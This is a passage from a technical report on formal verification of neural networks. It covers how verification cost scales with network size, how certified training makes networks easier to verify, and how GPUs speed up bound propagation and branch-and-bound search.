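nnenum solved 12 more queries in the later report than in the earlier one, although its entry lists the same code version in both. Easier images or faster machines could therefore account for much of the year's apparently rapid progress. Both sets of results are now old, so the absolute times are a poor guide to the speed of current tools.

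### A wider CNN-7

A 2026 comparison varied width instead, using CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in research on certified training, and a widened version of it. Each model was tested on 10,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The figures below are second-hand and need checking against the original.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the timeout rate rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, which means 775 more queries timed out. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it rose from 2.36% to 4.01%. At 8/255, it fell from 1.34% to 1.32%, a difference of two queries that chance could easily explain.

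Each network here was trained for its own ε, whereas the radius sweeps above raised ε on a fixed network, so the lower timeout rates at the larger ε don't contradict those sweeps. Training for 8/255 has to keep the bounds tight over a much larger box, which probably leaves few unstable neurons in either the narrower or the wider version. One pass then settles most queries, and extra width adds little to the search. Training for 2/255 can leave more unstable neurons and still reach good certified accuracy, so extra width adds more work.

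The time limit also affects the wider network more. If widening doubles the number of channels in every layer, most convolutions need four times as many multiplications, so a limit of 1,000 seconds allows about two fewer levels of splitting. A query that took 300 seconds on the narrower network would time out on the wider one even if its search tree were the same size.

The set of difficult queries may also have changed. A wider network is often more accurate, which can turn some misclassified or easily refuted images into robust ones close to the boundary, so its timeout rate and certified accuracy can rise together. At 8/255 there may also be fewer difficult queries, because networks trained for a large ε tend to misclassify more images, and those need no proof. Separating these explanations requires more than timeout rates. It also requires each model's number of unstable neurons, gap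 after the first pass, and number of proved and refuted queries.

### A size sweep on two-level lattice networks

A two-level lattice network is a ReLU network arranged to compute a maximum of minimums. It has N linear functions of the input and M sets of them, and it takes the smallest value in each set, then the largest of those M results. For example, max(min(x, 2 − x), 0) uses three linear functions in two sets. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier for only these networks.

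Proving an upper limit on the output is fairly easy. The output exceeds 1.5 only if every function in some set exceeds 1.5 at the same input. In the example, this is impossible for either set, because the first requires both x > 1.5 and 2 − x > 1.5, and the second requires 0 > 1.5. The verifier therefore has to check only M systems of linear inequalities, one for each set.

A lower limit is harder to verify, because a violation needs at least one function below the limit in every set. With M sets of two functions each, there are 2ᴹ ways to choose one function from each set. Instead of listing them all, Fast BATLLNN divides the input space into regions according to which of the N functions are below the limit, and checks each region. With n inputs there are at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k functions from N.

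For a fixed n, this number grows polynomially with N. Going from N = 8 to N = 64 with two inputs raises the maximum from 37 to 2,081, and going from N = 16 to N = 32 with 15 inputs raises it from 65,535 to 1.8 billion. When M = N, the worst-case computation for a lower limit grows as N^(n+4) times the computation for one linear program, which can be as impractical as exponential growth when n is large. Doubling N multiplies the worst-case computation by at least 64 with two inputs and by at least 524,288 with 15.

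In the size sweep, Ferlez and colleagues varied N from 16 to 512, with M = N and 15 inputs. They tested 20 random networks at each size, using 32 processor cores and a 300-second limit. Running times and the number of timeouts generally rose with N, but the shortest running time at each size rose much more slowly.

The paper's box plot leaves out the timeouts and counts them in separate bars. This is clear reporting, but it makes the boxes too low at the larger sizes. If 6 of 20 runs time out, the median of the remaining 14 lies between the 7th and 8th fastest runs, while the median of all 20 is between the 10th and 11th.

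Two further features make the sweep hard to use for curve fitting. Each query tested either an upper or a lower limit, chosen at random, so every box mixes two kinds of query with very different worst-case costs. The largest size also broke the upward trend. Sampling networks with N = 512 took too much memory, so Ferlez and colleagues drew the limits for those queries from the output ranges of the N = 256 networks. They think this substitution is the most likely cause of the break, so it is not evidence that costs level off.

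On 240 networks with two inputs and 256 to 16,384 neurons, Fast BATLLNN finished all 240 in 17 seconds, while the general verifiers nnenum, PeregriNN and α,β-CROWN finished 193, 186 and 153. The general verifiers had to work on a rearranged version of each network with many extra zero weights, which probably slowed them down. In the 2022 competition, on a selection of the same networks, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet each solved 32 queries, as many as Fast BATLLNN. How cost grows with size therefore depends on the verifier and its settings as well as on the network.

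Ferlez and colleagues describe the general tools' times as growing exponentially, but their plot orders queries by solving time, so a steep curve shows only that some queries take far longer than others. The slow queries may not be on the largest networks.

### Exponential, power law or neither

An exponential multiplies the cost by a constant factor for every added layer, while a power law multiplies it by a constant factor for every doubling of depth. Each has two adjustable numbers, so both pass exactly through any two measurements. MN-BaB's times on the image described earlier, 4.04 seconds with two layers and 131 with four, give these forecasts:

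| Hidden layers | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 s | 4 s |
| 4 | 131 s | 131 s |
| 6 | 71 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 4.6 years | 9 hours |

Both forecasts for six layers exceed the competition's five-minute limit. If either is right, the six-layer run times out and cannot show which curve is better.

The other data do not establish an exponential or a power law either. The CNN-7 comparison covers only two widths, and its timeout rates do not measure how much longer the unfinished queries would have taken. The residual networks differ in more than size. The lattice sweep covers a 32-fold range of N, but it has timeouts, mixed query types and a change of method at the largest size. The data do show that on some hard queries cost grows faster than the cost of a single pass, while many easy queries barely slow down.

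To distinguish exponential growth with depth from a power law, a sweep would need at least five or six depths, several trained networks at each, and an ε set to the same fraction of each query's robustness radius. The time limit would have to be long enough for more than half the runs at every depth to finish. The logarithm of the median time would then be linear in depth if growth were exponential, and linear in the logarithm of depth if it followed a power law. The results might fit neither, since training can change the gap from one depth to the next.

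## How training changes the cost for a network of the same size

Two networks with the same layers and number of weights can differ enormously in how much computation they take to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) used adversarial training and certified training on CNN-7, the seven-layer convolutional network from the width comparison. Adversarial training fits a network to the worst inputs that an attack can find, while certified training fits it to computed worst-case bounds. The verifier had up to 600 seconds per image.

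| Data set and ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Not broken by attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | adversarial | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |

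The last column covers only the first 500 test images, so it can exceed the column before it. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the two CIFAR-10 networks withstand the attack about equally often, but the verifier could prove the first network robust on almost no images.

### What training can change

A first-layer neuron is unstable when |z| is below Sε, where z is its input at the centre of the box and S is the sum of its absolute weights. Training can therefore make the neuron stable by lowering S or moving z away from zero. Shrinking the weights and bias by the same factor does not help, because z and S shrink together. Concentrating the weights on fewer inputs helps more. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Euclidean length as a single weight of 1, but their S is 10 instead of 1. This is one reason certified training often includes an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values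 of the weights.

In the earlier example, 246 of the layer's 1,000 neurons were unstable at ε = 8/255. Halving S while keeping the same spread of z reduces that number to 125 and the maximum number of leaves from 10⁷⁴ to about 10³⁸.

A larger margin makes verification easier only if it grows relative to the relaxation gap. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies both the margin and the gap by ten, so the query is exactly as hard as before.

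In the mixed-integer experiments of Tjeng and colleagues, a network trained with certified training had less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and verification was almost 40 times as fast.

### Training on interval bounds

Training lowers a loss, which is large when the network's scores favour the wrong class. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Certified training replaces m with a computed lower bound on the margin over the whole ε-box. The resulting verified loss, L_ver, is never smaller than the true worst-case loss.

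In the hand-worked network at ε = 1.4, the margin is 3 at the centre of the box and 0.2 at the worst point, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.6. The corresponding losses are 0.05, 0.60 and 1.04. Ordinary training would leave this network almost unchanged because the loss at the centre is already small, but training on L_ver can still reduce its loss of 1.04 substantially. The second neuron, b, causes the whole relaxation gap, so changing its output weight from −1 to 0 raises the interval bound to 0.2 and lowers L_ver to 0.60.

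The new network computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Interval arithmetic is exact for it, but its output is now constant wherever x₁ + x₂ is negative. Certified training makes this kind of trade throughout a real network, giving up functions that are hard to bound for ones that are easier to bound.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the original recipe, interval bound propagation (IBP) training. It minimises

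κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

where L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on input x with label y. During training, κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε grows from zero to its final value. The first version needed hundreds of passes through the data for this transition, because training was otherwise unstable. Better starting weights and an extra penalty later shortened it.

An interval pass takes only about twice as many multiplications as running the network, so a training program can run one at every step. De Palma reports that training with the loosest relaxations has produced the best networks, and attributes this to those relaxations behaving more smoothly during optimisation than tighter ones.

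### Mixed losses

Pure IBP training costs a lot of accuracy because it penalises the network for looseness in the bounds as well as for real weaknesses. Recent methods mix in the adversarial loss, L_adv, which is the ordinary loss at an input found by an attack. L_adv is never larger than the true worst-case loss, so the two losses bracket it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

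If the attack finds the worst corner in the hand-worked example, L_adv is 0.60 and the mixed loss at α = 0.5 is 0.82. CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. The average of 0.2 and −0.6 is −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.80. SABR runs interval arithmetic on a smaller box around the attack's input, and the size of that box serves the same purpose as α.

A small α gives a more accurate network with looser bounds, which branch and bound must tighten after training. Part of the computation therefore moves from training to verification. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with MTL-IBP, on which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds each. These were only 5% of the queries, but they took about 830 hours.

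When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds, total verification time for their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, but the same networks still offered the best trade-offs.

### Training neurons to stay on or off

Training can also penalize unstable neurons directly. If a neuron's input ranges from l to u, the product lu is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The ReLU-stability penalty, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds −tanh(1 + lu) for each neuron to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen weight. Before weighting, a neuron with the range −1 to 2 adds 0.76, and one with the range 1 to 3 adds almost −1. Computing l and u still requires a bounding pass at each training step.

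Neuron behaviour consistency, the method of Liu and colleagues, whose radius sweep appears above, avoids bounds altogether. It compares the network at x with the network at a nearby input x′. Ideally it would count the neurons that are on at both inputs or off at both, but a count gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The method instead uses the cosine similarity between vᵢ and vᵢ′, the vectors of values that enter layer i's ReLUs at the two inputs. The loss is

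L(f(x), y) − β · min over x′ of [Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, vᵢ′)/γᵢ − KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))].

The KL term measures how much the two outputs differ, β sets the strength of the penalty, and γᵢ gives the smallest layers the most weight. A short gradient search inside the ε-box finds the x′ with the least consistent behaviour. Agreement at that point makes a verifier more likely to be able to prove that a neuron is stable, but isn't itself a proof.

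The table shows results for the larger MNIST network from that sweep, trained at ε = 0.3 and verified at ε = 0.2. Madry, like TRADES, is a form of adversarial training. The mean times again exclude refuted queries.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Stable neurons | Proved | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 96.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 117.5 s |
| Madry | 99.3% | 95.5% | 10.0% | 0.2% | 119.8 s |
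| ReLU stability | 99.3% | 96.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 118.3 s |
| Behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 96.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 71.9 s |
| ReLU stability and consistency | 98.8% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 88.5% | 15.8 s |

On MNIST, training with behaviour consistency instead of TRADES cut the timeout rate from roughly 93% to 49%, as estimated from the average times with and without refuted queries. Accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. MNIST is an easy data set, though, and few harder ones allow an improvement with so little loss of accuracy.

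Surprisingly, the ReLU-stability penalty on its own left fewer stable neurons than TRADES, possibly because the ranges at ε = 0.3 were too wide for it to work. If l = −2 and u = 5, then 1 + lu = −9, where tanh is almost flat, so the penalty barely affects the weights. Behaviour consistency may have narrowed the ranges enough for the penalty to take effect.

At ε = 0.3, behaviour consistency alone made 52.5% of the neurons stable, but α,β-CROWN proved none of the queries. The combined method made 53.8% stable, and α,β-CROWN proved 38.9% of the queries. The share of stable neurons evidently doesn't explain this difference by itself, and probably the width of the remaining unstable ranges and how strongly those neurons affect the margin also matter.

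### One architecture, three kinds of training

The CORA benchmark in the yearly competition is well designed to isolate the effect of training. Ladner and colleagues describe a single architecture, with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Each data set has one network trained with the standard method, one with IBP and one with set-based training, which propagates zonotopes instead of intervals.

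The benchmark has 180 queries built from these nine networks and 60 specifications, so each specification presumably applies to all three networks for its data set. The time limit averages 30 seconds per query. The benchmark's designers kept it short because some proofs take days, and they consider such long runs hard to justify in practice.

The competition score adds up solved queries over all nine networks, so it can't show how much training helped. It also gives the same credit for a counterexample as for a proof. A network with standard training may be easy to refute at many of its images, so a verifier could score well on it even if its robust queries were hard to prove. A useful breakdown would list proved, refuted and undecided queries for each kind of training, paired by image.

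### The price in accuracy

The results below are among the best published in 2026 for CNN-7. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, adds a term to CC-IBP that keeps the network's internal features close to those of an adversarially trained teacher. The CC-Dist figures are averages over six training runs, while the MTL-IBP figures are for single networks from Ladner and colleagues.

| Data set and ε | CC-Dist, ordinary | CC-Dist, certified | MTL-IBP, ordinary | MTL-IBP, certified |
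|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.2% | 35.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.9% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CC-Dist's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 7 points lower than that of De Palma's adversarially trained networks at 2/255, and 23 points lower at 8/255. The gap would be larger against a network trained only for accuracy. The certified figures are lower bounds because a timeout counts as unproved. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 72.6%.

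Progress since 2025 has been modest. Kaulen and colleagues tuned several methods and compared their results with earlier ones, including those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark for certified training. SABR gained just over one percentage point in both ordinary and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and MTL-IBP gained about two on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly moved, and plain IBP is still among the best choices when ordinary accuracy matters most. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this radius, where architectures that restrict how fast the output can change do better.

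Distillation from a teacher may still raise these numbers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests another distillation method, AD-CERT, on the same architecture and radii.

Some of the published accuracy also comes from choosing training settings on the test images, which is common practice in the field. Kaulen and colleagues did this too, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation images, every set of trade-offs got worse.

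### Who would use such a network?

Few developers would accept a drop from 78% to 55% accuracy in exchange for proofs that cover about a third of the images. Most networks in use were designed for accuracy, and an auditor assessing one can't retrain it. Results on certified-trained image classifiers are weak evidence of whether that auditor's proof will finish.

Some systems require a proof as part of their specification, so a network without one is useless to them however accurate it is. The competition includes neural controllers trained together with a function meant to prove their stability, and aircraft-maintenance networks from Collins Aerospace, which points out that certification authorities must approve such products. Developers of these systems can treat verifiability as a requirement, like a limit on memory or response time, and choose the training method accordingly. Small networks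 can also protect larger systems. One proposal, from work on a benchmark for sentence classifiers, is to use verified models to screen inputs before they reach a more complex model.

This reply is strongest for controllers with a few inputs, where the property is known before training. It is much weaker for general image recognition, where nobody knows in advance which perturbations will matter and the loss of accuracy is large.

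### Reading a scaling curve

A plot of verification time against network size also reflects how the networks were trained. For the MTL-IBP CNN-7 at 2/255, verification timed out on 6.6% of images. For De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7, about 72% of images withstood the attack but had no proof after 600 seconds, more than ten times the share.

Training can change the slope of the curve as well as its height, so multiplying the curve by a constant would not correct it. Certified training reduces the gap anew at each network size, while the gap in an ordinary network can keep growing with depth. The residual networks in the previous section show both patterns. With greater depth, CROWN's success rate fell sharply on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 pair at 2/255, but it rose from the small to the medium CIFAR-100 network, whose training used worst-case bounds.

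Even when every network on a curve was trained with MTL-IBP, the networks may trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy differently. In the CNN-7 width comparison at 2/255, the wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4% against 83.5%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3% against 66.0%), so its extra timeouts may be partly due to its training settings. Solving time also depends on the training radius. Jia and Rinard found that it grew more slowly with ε on networks trained for a larger ε.

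For a network that can't be retrained, the relevant curves are those for networks trained the same way, even if their sizes match less closely. Running one bounding pass on a few dozen of the network's own inputs is a better guide than a curve for certified-trained networks of exactly the same size. Someone who can retrain the network can use the curve for certified-trained networks, but only after checking that those networks are accurate enough.

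## What GPUs change and what they do not

A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. In the estimate T ≈ N · t / p, a GPU reduces t, the time to bound one subproblem, and raises p, the number of subproblems in progress. It does not directly affect N, the number of subproblems, which is the part that can grow exponentially.

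### Why bound propagation suits a GPU

A GPU is fastest when it has many independent calculations of the same kind and can use each number many times after reading it from memory. CROWN's pass over the hidden neurons is close to ideal because the verifier multiplies an n × n matrix of coefficients by an n × n weight matrix. The n² results don't depend on one another, and each entry in the two matrices takes part in n multiplications.

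A single subproblem is less suited to a GPU. If the verifier keeps the hidden bounds from the first pass, it carries only one row of coefficients backwards and uses each weight once. For seven layers of 250 neurons, that is 375,000 multiplications, far too few to keep a GPU busy. Batching solves this because all subproblems share the same weights and differ only in how they treat the ReLUs. The verifier can stack the rows from 1,000 subproblems into one matrix and use each weight 1,000 times per read.

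The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs (LPs), moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and each move depends on the one before. Two subproblems usually need different moves and different numbers of moves, so a GPU cannot run them in lockstep. A CPU can solve separate LPs on separate cores, but it has tens of cores, not thousands. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, attribute the limited reach of earlier complete verifiers to the computation LPs require and their poor parallelism. Two of the older tools they tested could use only one CPU core effectively.

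The simplex method is more of an obstacle to using GPUs than linear programming itself, because gradient-style methods can solve the same relaxations on a GPU. In one comparison, a verifier of this kind needed hundreds of iterations per subproblem but was still 33 times as fast as LP-based branch and bound on the easiest queries.

### GPUPoly: one pass, 900 to 68,000 times as fast

GPUPoly is a GPU version of DeepPoly, which computes the same kind of backward bounds as CROWN. It does not split queries, so it speeds up only the first pass. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) compared it with the existing DeepPoly program on a 14-core CPU. Both proved the same number of properties. The times are medians per image on a V100 GPU.

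| Network | Neurons | Training | CPU | GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | normal | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | certified | 12 s | 0.54 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | certified | 38 s | 0.73 ms | 52,000 |
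| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | certified | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

(The paper's text gives a maximum of 250 for the normally trained networks, which does not match its own table of medians.)

Much of the speedup in the largest ratios comes from a change in the algorithm. GPUPoly runs an interval pass first and skips the backward pass for every neuron that is already stable, which would save time on a CPU too. Networks with certified training have few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly skips the backward pass for almost all of them. Median runtimes also make GPUPoly look faster than it is on these networks, because a small number of images take orders of magnitude longer.

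Even the factor of 920 is only partly due to hardware. By the CROWN cost formula, bounding six hidden layers of 500 neurons takes about 3.75 billion multiplications. A single 2.6 GHz core doing one multiplication per cycle would need 1.4 seconds, or perhaps three with the extra arithmetic that protects against rounding errors. The CPU program took 8.3 seconds on 14 such cores, so it probably used a small fraction of the machine's capacity.

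On one residual network with 558,000 neurons, training affected verification time more than the GPU did. GPUPoly took 397 seconds per image on the adversarially trained version at ε = 1/500, and 17 milliseconds on the version with certified training at ε = 8/255. Verification was 23,000 times faster with certified training on the same hardware and architecture, even though the radius was much larger.

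GPUPoly also uses less memory than a direct implementation. A full coefficient matrix for a layer of 100,000 neurons would have 10 billion entries and take up 40 GB. In a convolutional network most of those entries are zero, because each neuron depends only on a small window of the layer below, and that window widens slowly as the pass moves backwards. GPUPoly stores only the entries within these windows, packed into small dense matrices. If the matrices don't fit in memory, it processes the neurons in groups, which takes longer but gives the same bounds. Standard GPU libraries ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons, while GPUPoly handled a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons on a 16 GB card.

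### α-CROWN and β-CROWN: whole searches on a GPU

Xu and colleagues put α-CROWN inside branch and bound and tested optimised slopes and batching separately. They used three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172, 6,244 and 3,756 ReLUs, one CPU core, one GTX 1080 Ti GPU and a one-hour limit per query. The baseline solves an LP for each subproblem on the CPU. The table gives mean times.

| Queries | LP baseline | Batching only | Optimised slopes only | Both |
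|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 s | 587 s | 94 s | 12 s |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 s | 1,470 s | 362 s | 42 s |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 s | 3,014 s | 1,384 s | 634 s |
| Wide network | 3,326 s | 3,457 s | 737 s | 375 s |
| Deep network | 2,855 s | 2,999 s | 287 s | 82 s |

Batching alone was slightly slower than the LP baseline, because fixed slopes gave bounds so loose that they cancelled the benefit of processing hundreds of subproblems at once. Optimising the slopes without batching gave a speedup of 2 to 10 times, and adding batching gave a further 2 to 9 times. Batching could in theory give a speedup equal to the batch size, which was 200 to 400. It fell far short of that, probably because a single subproblem on these networks already occupied a good part of the GPU.

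The "optimised slopes only" column doesn't perfectly isolate the algorithm's effect, because those runs also used the GPU, one subproblem at a time. But Xu and colleagues ran the full method without a GPU, and on a single CPU core it was still much faster than the LP baseline. Running it on eight cores was less than eight times faster than on one, and still much slower than using one core with the GPU.

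The last three rows probably understate the gain. The LP baseline timed out on 35% to 54% of those queries, and each timeout seems to count as only 3,600 seconds. Counting timeouts this way also lowers the new method's mean. On the wide network, it left 8.5% of queries undecided, and these account for about 306 seconds of its 375-second mean.

This verifier still needed an LP solver for cases that bound propagation could not settle. Xu and colleagues show why with a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, so the property "output ≥ 0" holds. Splitting both neurons gives four subproblems, and two of them require one neuron to be on while the other, identical neuron is off. An LP solver detects the contradiction. Their bound propagation ignored the split constraints and returned a lower bound of −1 for both subproblems, so the search could never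 finish with bound propagation alone. The verifier therefore passed subproblems to an LP solver on the CPU once 12,000 were open.

Wang and colleagues removed this bottleneck with β-CROWN, which includes the split constraints in the bound. If the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output is −x, and the first split requires x ≤ 0. Adding x to the output can therefore only lower it. The sum is −x + x = 0, so the output has a lower bound of 0 and the subproblem closes without an LP. The reported speedup of up to 1,000 times over LP-based search comes from the GPU, the better bounds and the avoided LPs together.

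### Current figures

No one seems to have recently measured a leading verifier on both CPUs and GPUs. Throughput has risen: Xu and colleagues' verifier processed about 220 subproblems per second on the easy queries in 2020, while Clip-and-Verify reached 14,000 in 2025. But the 2025 networks were small controllers, so the ratio is a poor measure of progress.

The yearly competition offers indirect evidence, because teams choose between machines of similar price. The options Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 include a machine with 64 virtual CPU cores and no GPU, and one with 32 cores and a 24 GB A10G GPU. The teams behind the eight highest-placed tools all chose the A10G machine. Brix and colleagues report that every team used only CPUs in 2020.

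A GPU is not essential, though. NNV came fifth in 2026, and all its methods run on the CPU except one that gives only probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN still proved the most queries in the CPU-only tests by Troxell and colleagues.

### A better starting point, the same growth

Each level of splitting doubles the size of a full binary tree, so a machine that is s times as fast can search log₂ s more levels in the same time. A speedup of 44 times adds about 5.5 levels, 1,000 times adds about ten, and even 68,000 times adds only about 16.

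The invented model from the discussion of radius shows what ten levels are worth. In that model, the number of levels needed rises steadily as ε approaches the robustness radius r*. With a limit of ten minutes per query:

| Subproblems per second | Levels within the limit | Largest provable ε, as a share of r* |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 68% |
| 14,000 | 22 | 80% |
| 14 million | 32 | 92% |

A single bounding pass benefits much more, because its running time grows polynomially with width and depth. Under the CROWN formula, a 1,000-fold speedup allows ten times the width or about 32 times the depth in the same time.

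Xu and colleagues' results provide a small test of whether real searches behave this way. Neither the LP baseline nor the GPU verifier timed out on the easy and medium queries, so their averages are complete.

| | Easy | Medium | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subproblems, LP baseline | 585 | 1,471 | 2.5 times |
| Subproblems, GPU verifier | 2,589 | 9,233 | 3.6 times |
| Time per subproblem, LP baseline | 0.89 s | 0.91 s | none |
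| Time per subproblem, GPU verifier | 4.6 ms | 4.6 ms | none |

The GPU verifier handled each subproblem almost 200 times as fast as the LP baseline in both groups of queries, which is consistent with a constant-factor speedup. But it needed more subproblems than the baseline, and that number grew faster with difficulty, so its overall speedup fell from a factor of 44 in the easier group to 32 in the harder one. It probably needed more subproblems because it ran only ten gradient steps on each and missed contradictory splits. Two groups of queries on one network are weak evidence. The earlier study that supplied the queries had also sorted them by how long the LP baseline took, but that should have exaggerated the baseline's growth, not the GPU verifier's.

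### Cheap bounds make tighter methods affordable

The calculation above holds the method fixed, but GPUs have also changed which methods are practical. The main argument that hardware affects growth is that a verifier can use the extra speed to compute tighter bounds, which close branches earlier and reduce N.

α-CROWN is an example. An LP solver takes the bounds on the hidden neurons as fixed, while gradient steps can improve them together with the final bound. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the GPU bound soon overtakes the LP bound for this reason.

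Zhou, Brix and colleagues rewrote the bound formula for cutting planes so that all subproblems can share one set of cuts, even where a split has already fixed some of the neurons involved. Without this, the verifier would have to edit the cuts separately for every subproblem, which would slow down a large batch. Brix and colleagues credit the successful tools in the first three competitions with using accelerators to handle tighter formulations. The top two tools of 2022 combined GPU branch and bound with cuts or constraints on several neurons at once.

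Suppose a query needs 30 levels of splitting with fast bounds. Tighter bounds take 100 times as long to compute but reduce this to 20 levels. With the fast bounds, the CPU processes 14 subproblems per second and the GPU processes 14,000.

| | Fast bounds, 30 levels | Tight bounds, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 4.9 years | 173 days |
| GPU | 43 hours | 4.2 hours |

The tighter method saves the same factor of about ten on either machine, but it is practical only on the GPU. If the bounds always remove a third of the levels, the saving grows with difficulty, to a factor of about 10,000 for a query that needs 60 levels. So the argument that GPUs have indirectly slowed the growth is correct. But the growth is still exponential, since each additional level of difficulty multiplies the work by about 1.6 instead of 2.

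Some tight methods gain little from a GPU. GCP-CROWN, for example, still has to wait for a mixed-integer solver on the CPU to produce its cuts.

### Dividing a verification run between two GPUs

A network or batch that is too large for one GPU can be split across several. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for this from the training of large models and tested them on pairs of 48 GB GPUs, measuring memory use but not speed.

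Tensor parallelism divides both the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices. Each of the two GPUs multiplies its own part, and they then add their partial results. On the network with 262,144 hidden neurons, peak memory per GPU fell by almost half, from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. To avoid communicating at every backward step, the implementation uses intervals for some hidden neurons, which loosens the bounds. The output bounds on a two-layer MNIST network still matched the single-GPU result to within rounding, but the looseness grows with depth and made the six-layer bounds worthless, as described earlier.

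Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the stored weights across the GPUs. Just before each layer's calculation, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the full weight matrix, and afterwards they discard the parts they received. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% for four layers of width 4,096 or 8,192, and by 39% for eight layers of width 4,096.

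Adding more GPUs would help the second scheme only up to a point. With L layers of width n, C live coefficient matrices and P GPUs, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak per GPU as

n² · (L/P + 1 + C),

compared with n² · (L + C) on a single GPU. For L = 4 and C = 1, two GPUs reduce the peak to 80% and eight to 50%, but no number of GPUs gets below 40%. The estimate is pessimistic for two GPUs, where the measured peak was about 66%, partly because it leaves out the library's own buffers.

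Branch and bound fills memory with a separate set of slopes for each subproblem, and neither scheme addresses this. The MNIST network has 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes took 1.5 GB because 4,096 subproblems were processed at once. Sharding the weights did not reduce peak memory, which rose from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per GPU.

The slope memory depends on the batch size. With 512 subproblems the peak was 212 MB, and each additional subproblem took about 0.37 MB. At that rate, a 24 GB card could hold about 65,000 subproblems. Larger networks leave much less room. For a CIFAR-100 residual network with 95 MB of weights, the slopes took more than 4 GB before the search made its first split.

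Vorobyov and Ilyushin also describe how easy it is to compare two versions that are doing different work. In early runs, two GPUs appeared to be 27 times better than one, but the single-GPU version was enlarging its batches automatically and discarding some subproblems early. The advantage disappeared once both versions processed the same subproblems.

### Finding out what limits a query

Three short measurements are usually enough to tell whether better hardware would help.

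1. Run the first bounding pass alone, and record its time, its peak memory and the bound.
2. Start the search with a batch of about 256 subproblems and keep doubling it. Record the throughput and peak memory each time, and stop when throughput levels off or memory runs out.
3. Let the search run for a few minutes at the best batch size, then forecast the total time from the average gain per level, as in the earlier discussion of search trees.

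| Observation | Limit | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The first pass runs out of memory | Memory for weights and coefficients | Bounding neurons in groups, a card with more memory, or sharding |
| Memory runs out while throughput is still rising | Memory for slopes | A card with more memory, fewer separate slopes, or a second GPU with its own subproblems |
| The first pass uses up most of the time limit | Computation | A faster GPU, or intervals for some hidden neurons |
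| Throughput has levelled off and the forecast is up to ten times the limit | Computation | A faster GPU, or several GPUs with separate subproblems |
| The GPU is idle while the CPU is busy | The LP or mixed-integer solver | More or faster CPU cores, or fewer calls to the solver |
| The forecast is 1,000 times the limit or more | Search | Tighter bounds, cuts, better splitting or a smaller ε |

Between ten and 1,000 times the limit, a large cluster might finish the query, but tighter bounds are usually worth trying first.

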